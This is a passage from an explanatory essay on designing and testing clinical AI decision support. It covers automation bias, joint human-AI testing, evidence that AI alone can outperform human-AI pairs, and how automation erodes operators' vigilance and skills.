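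Making pilots do all the planning also led to some inefficient routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way round the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. Pilots would get help with the search but would still have to compare the options. Layton and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that pilots might focus on the options shown and miss a better one. On the ward, the same idea would mean showing the evidence for bleeding beside the evidence for sepsis, instead of showing only the more likely diagnosis.

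### Programs that criticise

A computer can also comment on work the person has already done. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. Such a program can be useful even if it lacks the knowledge to solve the whole problem. It also suits people who don't want to give up the decision.

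The best-known example comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists must identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. They test the blood against cells with known markers and rule out antibodies one by one. Stephanie Guerlain and her colleagues at Ohio State University built a program that let technologists do this reasoning on screen and interrupted them when a step looked wrong, such as ruling out an antibody on weak evidence.

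In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who received these critiques with technologists who had no decision support. The technologists who received critiques misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases (p < 0.000005), although the p-value doesn't measure how many errors the critiques prevented. The team published a fuller evaluation in 1999.

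The comparison shows that criticism was better than no help, but not whether it was better than giving an answer, since neither group received one. The blood-bank task also suits this approach because technologists already mark their conclusions step by step, so the program can track their reasoning without adding to their work.

A computer can't detect most of a nurse's reasoning, so a critiquing program has to work from what the nurse records. If the nurse records "check again in four hours" for a patient on a beta blocker, the program could display a question about whether the drug is hiding a fast pulse. But if the nurse hasn't noticed that the patient looks grey, there may be nothing to critique until it is too late. The program might also give no response because it wasn't designed to detect the problem, and the nurse could mistake that for approval. A ward would still need warnings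 that don't depend on the nurse acting first.

### Dividing work between people and machines

The older way to design such a partnership was to divide the tasks between people and machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each did better. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

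In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, ranging from full human control to full computer control. At one middle level, the computer suggests a single option. At the next, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the one after that, it does so unless the person objects in time. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens added that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An AI system on a hospital ward might collect vital signs and calculate a risk score automatically, but leave the decision to call for help entirely to the nurse.

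Critics object that moving a task to a machine changes the tasks left to people. Sidney Dekker and Woods argued this in 2002, and the flight-planning experiment illustrates it. The automatic version was designed to take over only the search for a route and leave its evaluation to the pilot, but pilots evaluated routes differently because they had not searched for them.

A fixed division of work can also fail when conditions change, as Naikar and colleagues' studies of ships' crews suggest. The 1951 list is out of date, because AI can now recognise patterns and improvise in ways that no machine could then. The scales still give hospitals and regulators a clear way to state what a machine may do without permission, but they are much less useful for judging whether the person can do the remaining work.

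Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, propose defining the person's role before designing the interface. A team first describes the task as people actually do it. For each part, the team lists ways AI could support or replace the person and describes what the person would then do. The team rates that role low, medium or high on whether people would keep using their knowledge and keep learning. If the ratings are poor, the team changes the AI's functions and tries again.

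Zinsli and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional heating company that wants to prepare quotations faster. If an AI analysed the building data and produced the requirements, engineers would understand too little to check them. The design therefore has engineers do this work without AI. When they choose a heating system, they propose options and the AI lists evidence for and against each. This protects their expertise but leaves the data analysis as slow as before, although speed was one of the company's reasons for wanting AI. A real company might not accept that, and Zinsli and colleagues did not try the method on one.

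### From interviews to a screening application

Decision-centred design starts from difficult decisions instead of a list of tasks to allocate. Designers identify a few key decisions through cognitive task analysis, build a display to support them, and test the display on realistic incidents. Militello led a project of this kind between 2010 and 2014 to help American primary care doctors manage colorectal cancer screening.

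Many hospitals had added automatic reminders to their electronic records, but in 2012 only 65 per cent of eligible adults were up to date with screening, and another 28 per cent had never been screened. Militello's team watched clinicians discuss screening with patients and interviewed them in several rounds. They found that doctors had trouble establishing a patient's history because past results were scattered among progress notes, laboratory reports and specialists' reports. During a short appointment, doctors often asked the patient instead, although patients' memories were unreliable.

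The team drew up six cognitive requirements, meaning things that doctors had to work out or know. Four of them show how specific these were:

- Doctors had to know whether a patient needed routine screening or surveillance, which means repeated tests because of earlier findings. Surveillance patients carry a higher risk, so delay matters more.
- They needed an overall picture of past tests.
- They had to know where the patient was in the current cycle. If a doctor ordered a test and no report came back, the record gave little sign of what had gone wrong.
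- They had to consider illnesses and medicines that affect the choice of test. A colonoscopy often involves anaesthesia, for example, which is risky for some patients.

The application extracted the relevant data from the existing record and put it on one screen. A timeline showed past tests, and a panel showed the most recent action. The screen also included at-a-glance recommendations and links to the full reports. This put the recommendations beside the evidence doctors needed to check them. The team also made educational materials for patients.

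To test the application, 24 clinicians worked through mock patients online and ten did so in person at a veterans' medical centre. Those ten also used the ordinary record, with these average results:

| Measure | Application | Ordinary record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Time (seconds) | 187 | 263 |
| Screens opened | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Mouse clicks | 15 | 25 |
| Rated mental effort | 21 | 52 |

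These differences were too large to put down to chance, except for the difference in mouse clicks, which was borderline. The result is more impressive because clinicians were presumably more used to the ordinary record. But the questions concerned the information that the team had built the screen to show. The evaluation establishes that doctors could find a patient's history faster and more accurately with the screen, but not that they made better recommendations or that more patients had the test.

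### What clinicians find useful in AI

AI can add predictions and comparisons that a doctor could not find in a record. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest treating an AI screen as a collection of "intelligent reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision. In one of their prototypes, a doctor selects a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis. The screen then shows the predicted risk that the patient will need an additional drug, and how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients. The doctor can try another plan and see how the prediction changes.

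In one study, researchers designed eight types of cue, including unusual features of a case, what other doctors did and direct recommendations. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictory information, while others led them to consider alternatives or settle on a plan. Physicians valued a cue when it addressed a difficult part of the decision, fitted what they were trying to do at that moment, and added to what they already knew.

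This helps explain why accurate software can be unpopular. An AI is often most accurate on straightforward patients, whom clinicians can judge without help. Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 studies of clinicians' experiences and found similar complaints. One emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because it "has not proved helpful to what we do next". Clinicians also pointed out that the software lacked information that they could observe at the bedside.

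Clinicians in the review generally liked systems that recommended something specific, such as a drug dose, provided the advice was practical and not too directive, so the review doesn't support a simple rule against giving answers. They disliked bare percentages, and one hospital soon replaced them with three risk categories. When software explained a score, clinicians wanted to know which factors they could change, so telling them that an elderly patient's age raised the risk was of little use.

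Clinicians' opinions of a system predict well whether they will use it, but are a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. The pilots in 1994 were delighted with the planning software, and one said colleagues would have to be dragged away from it. The physicians in Sivaraman's study described how the cues affected their thinking, but the study can't show whether their patients would have done better.

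### Which effort to remove

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, looked for mental effort that AI should leave to people. They used the critical decision method to interview four experienced emergency call handlers at West Midlands Police in England, then sorted the mental work into "pain points", which tire people without improving the decision, and "value points", where thinking improves the result.

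Finding the caller was a better job for AI than recognising an emergency. The call handlers said they usually knew how urgent a call was within a minute, sometimes from the shouting in the background. But when the location data were poor, they had to search several systems by hand while trying to comfort someone in distress. The right sources were well known, so the search took effort but little judgement. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon recommend automating it and letting the call handler review the result.

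Some tasks required both memory and expertise. Call handlers have to choose a category for each incident, which determines the form they fill in and the questions they ask. The full list was hard to remember, and one person said half the room would forget the category for unlawful encampments. Deciding which category fitted an ambiguous call required expertise. Software could therefore suggest likely categories and let the call handler choose.

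The advice about emergencies depends on four people's confidence in their own judgement. Nobody checked it against recordings of calls and their outcomes, and call handlers may never learn about some of the emergencies they missed. Control rooms also struggle to keep staff, so many call handlers have less experience than those four. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon acknowledge that AI might help newer staff more, and they think it could help detect less obvious emergencies.

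### Using nurses' own concern as a signal

CONCERN, the early warning system that learns from nurses' record-keeping, tries to share the expert judgement nurses already have. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* explains that doctors move between wards and have little time to read nurses' notes, so the nurse and the doctor may understand the same patient's condition quite differently.

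Paper charts made a nurse's concern easier to see. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that a nurse could circle a number in red or put coloured paper at the front of the chart. The electronic record has no equivalent that stands out. CONCERN makes the nurse's worry visible again by showing its risk estimate to the whole team. For the grey patient, extra measurements and a comment at two in the morning could raise his score while his pulse was still normal, and the doctor would see the higher score without reading every note.

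A trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays randomly assigned wards to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The risk of death was about 36 per cent lower on wards with CONCERN. Patients there were about 25 per cent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which one would expect if staff acted on warnings sooner.

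This is much stronger evidence than a test with mock patients because it comes from real ones. But the comparison was with usual care, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' concern. A warning system based only on vital signs might have achieved some of that benefit.

CONCERN also depends on nurses' charting habits, which could change. If nurses learn that extra comments raise the score, some may write them to get a doctor's attention. If the hospital installs software that writes notes automatically, the number of entries may no longer show which nurses are worried. The hospital would then have to check whether the old patterns still predicted anything.

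### Designing for work that does not yet exist

Interviews have the same weakness, since experts can describe only the work they have done. A nurse who has never used a predictive AI can explain how to spot a deteriorating patient on a round. That explanation may be a poor guide to the job once the AI has taken over the routine checks and the nurse visits fewer beds. Researchers call this the envisioned-world problem.

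Designing for work that does not yet exist was especially difficult when the United States Army asked Militello how many people should fly its future helicopters, because neither the aircraft nor most of the automation existed. Her team developed a method called integrated cognitive analysis over a nine-month project. They studied current work and produced design ideas, then repeatedly evaluated and revised those ideas.

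The method combines several techniques because each has a gap that another can fill. Interviews reveal what makes today's missions difficult, but a pilot's story is hard to turn into a design for a whole aircraft. Work analysis still applies when the equipment changes, though its diagrams can mean little to engineers until somebody adds examples from the interviews. Computer simulations can test how a smaller crew would cope with a series of events, but they tend to oversimplify unless the modellers include complications that pilots have described.

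The team advised the Army that attack and reconnaissance missions would still need a full crew, but that a smaller crew would probably be enough for predictable work such as resupply. NASA later used the method to recommend crews for missions to Mars. Militello regards these projects as successes. The advice was accepted, but showing that it was right would require flights with crews of different sizes. The method also takes so much labour that most hospitals may be unable to use it.

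A cheaper approach is to imitate the future system and watch people use it. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, did this with perfusionists, who run the machine that replaces a patient's heart and lungs during surgery. The researchers interviewed them about their work, revised simple screen drawings with them, and then built an interactive prototype. The prototype had no AI, and clinical experts wrote its recommendations by hand.

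Eight perfusionists took part in the research, before anyone had spent money on training a model. Five of them took the final test and completed 84 per cent of the tasks. The perfusionists preferred a decision tree, which explains the advice as a series of yes-or-no checks, to a table of probabilities or a description of what would have changed the advice. They also wanted to keep control of the decision.

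Advice written by experts will usually make sense, but a real AI may be wrong in ways that no expert would think of. A hospital that tests a simulated AI with its nurses should include some plausible bad advice, such as a low risk score for the grey patient. It should also repeat the interviews a few months after the real system arrives, when nurses can describe how their job has changed.

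## Testing people and AI together

A hospital can't tell how well its nurses will do with an AI by measuring the accuracy of each separately. Some nurse-AI pairs do better than either would alone, while others do worse than the AI alone. The hospital therefore has to test nurses using the AI, and the test has to include patients the AI gets wrong.

### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose the ward nurse alone judges 80 patients in 100 correctly, the AI alone judges 85 correctly, and both are right about the same 70. The nurse is then right about 10 patients the AI gets wrong, the AI is right about 15 the nurse gets wrong, and both are wrong about the last 5. If the nurse has the final say, the pair could judge anywhere from 70 patients correctly, if the nurse chooses the wrong answer in every disagreement, to 95, if the nurse always chooses the right one. For the pair to beat the AI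 alone, the nurse has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements, and testing the nurse and the AI separately doesn't measure whether the nurse can do that.

The scores also don't show how often the nurse and the AI are wrong about the same patients. If the nurse were wrong about every patient the AI got wrong, even choosing perfectly between their answers would give a score of only 85.

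Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. People from the same pool did two tasks with the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

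People working with the AI on the reviews would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer it gave. With the AI's help on the birds, people scored higher than either they or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both results, but the experiment did not test it.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

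Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence suggests it is wrong. Relying on an AI is justified, and not a bias, when a person has good reason to think the AI is right about this kind of case and no available evidence suggests otherwise.

Suppose an AI rates a patient as low risk. If the patient looks well and has steady vital signs, a nurse who moves on to the next bed has relied on the AI reasonably. If the patient is grey and restless and the nurse moves on because of the AI's rating, that is automation bias. Both judgments hold even if the first patient collapses an hour later and the second turns out to be fine.

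People can also rely on an AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. A radiologist and an AI may both misread the same shadow on an X-ray, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

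To measure automation bias, researchers need to know both how often people accept a program's bad advice and how well they judge the same kind of case alone. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 per cent of a program's wrong advice on mammograms. Some of those physicians might have made the same errors without the program, so these figures alone are not a fair measure of automation bias.

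Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a study in which Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI. When the AI's predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

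Training may not prevent such errors either. Bihorac also describes a trial in Pakistan in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues then planted errors in three of the six AI suggestions available to half of them. In one case the AI cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never received, which should have made them suspicious. Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with only accurate advice. Every physician could consult an AI, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from following bad advice and how much from missing out on good advice. It also doesn't show how much worse they might have done without the course.

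### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have been developing a method called joint activity testing since 2020. It puts into practice Woods's older idea that designers should judge people and machines as one system. The test has three steps:

1. The testers choose cases by how well the AI performs on them, from cases where its output is accurate to cases where it is badly misleading.
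2. People who do the work, or are training for it, judge the cases with the AI and without it.
3. The testers compare the two sets of judgements separately at each level of AI performance.

The last step matters because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose nurses alone recognise 80 per cent of emergencies. With an AI, they recognise 90 per cent of the emergencies it predicts well, but only 30 per cent of those it gets badly wrong. If the AI is badly wrong about one emergency in 20, the nurses recognise 87 per cent overall. The hospital would see an improvement, even though the chance of getting help had fallen from 80 per cent to 30 for patients whose emergencies the AI got badly wrong.

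Asking users whether the AI helps isn't a good substitute for testing people and AI together. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the three researchers, mentions a study of software developers who took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

Because the testers choose the cases, the method can't show how often an AI will fail in practice. A hospital would have to get that figure from the AI's record on its own patients and then combine it with the test results.

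### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods published their largest test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, under the title *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten past cases from intensive care on a screen for monitoring patients from a distance. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. It came in four versions:

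- no AI
- a prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations, which marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They did well if they gave higher ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency than to those who didn't.

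Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading. For example, if participants without AI rated their concern 4 points higher on average for emergencies than for other cases, a 60 per cent improvement would widen that gap to 6.4 points. A 100 per cent loss would eliminate the gap, and a 120 per cent loss would make participants more concerned about the patients who were safe.

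The losses were nearly twice as large as the gains, but a bad AI could still look good on average. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, participants would still gain on average as long as fewer than about a third of the predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might buy an AI that was wrong about one patient in five.

Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the marked data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "swept everything else away". These results suggest that designers can't rely on people to catch bad advice just because the screen shows the evidence beside it. The annotations might have had more influence if the prediction had been less conspicuous,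 but the experiment did not compare different ways of drawing it.

Testing the participants and the AI separately would have made the combination look promising. Neither did better on every case, and the AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. But when the screen showed a misleading prediction, participants got those easy cases wrong too. They had the data that contradicted the prediction in front of them, so this fits the definition of automation bias. Further analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, and that participants couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

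The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so its results are much stronger evidence about students than about experienced staff. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI's mistakes. But participants could not see patients at the bedside. A ward nurse who sees that a patient is grey has evidence that these participants lacked, and might resist a low score more often.

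### Doctors with an AI that gets worse

The nurse study varied the quality of the AI from case to case. An AI can also get worse over time, for example after a faulty update, and its users would then need to notice the change. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026) describes a randomised experiment on this problem. Neely (2026) summarises the experiment's results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

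Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5 per cent said so.

The physicians did not follow the AI blindly. If it was wrong every time in the last stage, they must have rejected its answer in more than half the cases. However, most apparently treated its errors as isolated and did not conclude that the system had failed. Automation bias may not account for the whole fall in performance, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the pictures in that stage. This may have made the task harder even without an AI.

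One group had to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Designers often recommend this because it should protect people's own reasoning. Judging first did not improve performance, and in the last stage this group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Because the groups were small, the result is stronger evidence that judging first has no large benefit than that it does harm.

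A review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues had a similar result. According to its summary, reproduced in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Fitton, 2025), clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. Neither finding shows why, and a hospital shouldn't assume that asking nurses to judge first will make them better at catching the AI's errors.

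The heart-sound study tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training. The AI system also failed more abruptly than most do. The paper calls its results initial evidence. A slower decline in the system's performance could be even harder to notice, though physicians would also have more time to learn from it.

### When the AI does better alone

These experiments raise a radical objection to modelling expert knowledge. If an AI working alone is more accurate than an expert nurse working with or without it, a hospital could let the AI decide. A screen designed around the nurse's reasoning would then only help the nurse make the decisions less accurate.

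Substantial evidence supports this objection. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and compared human-AI pairs with people alone and with whichever partner was better alone. They repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The figures below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that the pair did worse.

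| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, yet both found that AI usually helps people but that a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 review, pairs did better than either partner alone when the person started out better than the AI (effect size 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI started out better (effect size -0.54).

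The averages cover very different experiments, and only 54 in the newer review measured how the AI performed alone. Without the eight most unusual of these, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports dividing the work, although these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The experiments may also underestimate what practice can achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Typically, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or learning the right answers. In the few experiments that gave people both the answers and the AI's explanations, pairs tended to beat the better partner by 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero. When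 people got explanations but no answers, pairs fell short by 0.31. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive the answers or not, so something else could explain the difference.

Knowing the outcome of a decision doesn't always help people catch an AI's mistakes. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute asked 223 doctors to treat imaginary patients with an unproven drug, with help from an AI that predicted who would respond. Khusainov (2026), on the Russian site Medical Insider, reports that doctors often kept following the AI's wrong classifications even though they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. A single recovery doesn't show that the drug worked, because patients can get better without it.

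In medicine, the boldest version of the objection comes from Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking patients' histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease, and that doctors who correct it will probably make care worse.

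epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives some of their evidence. GPT-4 alone reached a median of 92 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it reached 76 per cent. A later model, o3, put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, and physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset. Newer models have since replaced both. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a rarer kind of evidence, a randomised trial with real patients. People with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

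AI alone now does better at diagnosing from written cases and at several parts of a simulated consultation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated patients or from cases where somebody has already collected and written down the relevant facts. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, so both stand to gain if hospitals accept the argument.

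AI and physicians are closer in performance in medical imaging. Emanuel and his colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports a heart ultrasound trial in which AI interpretations were no worse than human ones, within the margin the researchers allowed. The cardiologists who checked the drafts couldn't tell which ones came from AI.

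### What people can still add

The data partly support the argument that people are needed for rare and unusual cases. Medical Economics notes a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. The nursing participants also handled some patients better than the AI did, but they lost that advantage once they saw its prediction. A person who could have judged an unusual case correctly alone is no safeguard if the AI's prediction changes their mind. Difficulty alone doesn't give people an advantage either, since o3 did far better than physicians on complex cases.

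A better-supported reply is that people have information the AI lacks. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. In the CONCERN trial, patients were less likely to die when software shared signs of nurses' concern with the whole team, which also suggests that what nurses notice is worth collecting.

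Berger and colleagues point out that combining separate human and AI judgements by a formula reliably produces better results than either alone, which is usually not the case when a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes one study of this kind, in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses because people and AI made different errors. The study used only written cases, so people had no extra information from the bedside.

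A hospital could try the same approach by having nurses record their worry before they see the AI's score, then letting software combine the two. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, physicians who judged first still made the final decision themselves. Models of expert knowledge would be useful here because they describe what nurses notice that the record leaves out. The advantage could shrink as hospitals record more. For example, if a camera could measure skin colour reliably, the AI would have that cue too.

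The last reply, from *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, is that an AI has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility, so people must provide ethical judgement and accountability. Experiments on accuracy can neither support nor refute this argument. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, researchers often discuss accountability but seldom test it.

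There is good reason to hold a person responsible for what the AI does, but less reason to have that person approve every prediction, especially where tests show that the approval makes the result worse. A hospital could instead make someone responsible for choosing the AI, deciding which patients it may assess, and withdrawing it when it fails.

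## How automation weakens the skill and attention it depends on

A hospital can withdraw a failing AI only if someone notices the failure and staff can do the work without the AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both harder. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers handled normal operation and people had to step in when something went wrong.

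### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has three premises:

- Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks".
- Operators also have to monitor the automatic system, and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens.
- Operators no longer practise the work, so they lose the skills they would need to take over.

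Bainbridge concluded that operators are least prepared when they have to take over from the automation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job takes more skill than normal running. An operator who takes over suddenly also knows little about the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

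Better automation makes the problem worse. Suppose a nurse has to spot 40 deteriorating patients a year unaided. If an AI gives the first warning for 90 per cent of them, the nurse spots only four, and if a better version does so for 98 per cent, fewer than one. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. She also warned that the damage could take a generation to appear, because the people monitoring plants in 1983 had once run them by hand.

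Designers commonly leave people whatever tasks remain after automation, but they can avoid this. Analysts who use cognitive work analysis, for example, study the whole job before they decide who does what. AI has also changed which tasks are left over. It can now do many tasks that programmers in 1983 could not have specified, and people increasingly have to check the results.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this change for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps. The user has to approve steps, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences, but the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them. Many users stop paying attention to what they approve. Bainbridge had identified part of this problem. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot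 check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

### How long people can keep watch

People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments, published around 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can sustain their attention for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect the signals instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

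Recent estimates of the limit are shorter. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. Some lifeguards' performance fell after five minutes. The size of the decline depended on the lifeguards' experience, their memory capacity and the number of bathers, but none of these factors eliminated it.

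Sharpe and colleagues argue that such lapses may come from a biological limit on attention, though employers often blame training or motivation. Attention declines even in experts, in motivated people, and in meditators with years of practice. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but don't remove it. If training can't overcome the limit, designers should fit the job to it. They could rotate people between tasks, adjust the automation when an operator's attention drops, and give people time to catch up before they take control.

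Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved such a limit exists. Experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and the procedures, so laboratory results may overstate the problem in real control rooms. Sharpe led both the review and the lifeguard study, so independent confirmation would help. The review's effect sizes look very large, but they don't show that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, because the statistic it used (partial eta squared) leaves out variation from other sources, such as lasting differences between people.

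The case for shorter spells of monitoring is that performance falls over time and training hasn't reliably prevented the decline. This holds even without an absolute limit on how long people can monitor well. Researchers still need to compare redesigned jobs with better training on the same realistic task, and safety-critical industries have no agreed maximum for continuous monitoring.

A ward nurse on an ordinary round is partly protected from lapses in attention because the nurse moves around, talks to patients and has something to do at most beds. A nurse who spends the night watching 30 patients' risk scores on a screen is much less protected.

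### What pilots remember

Some skills survive automation better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers turned off different automatic systems and scored how well the pilots managed without them.

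The pilots could still handle the aircraft, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots which way to steer) turned off. When the researchers turned both off, the pilots stayed on course in 47 of 48 tasks during the arrival but missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, seven pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the correct heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the navigation errors the researchers recorded.

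The researchers also disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments. When the pilot's altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters. All five strayed from their assigned altitude.

In Rasmussen's terms, practised routines lasted, while reasoning about unfamiliar problems suffered. The study can't show that automation caused this, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. A 1971 experiment makes disuse a more plausible cause. Its researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

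Following the automation closely might help pilots keep these skills. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). But attentive pilots may navigate better even if paying attention hasn't preserved their skill.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

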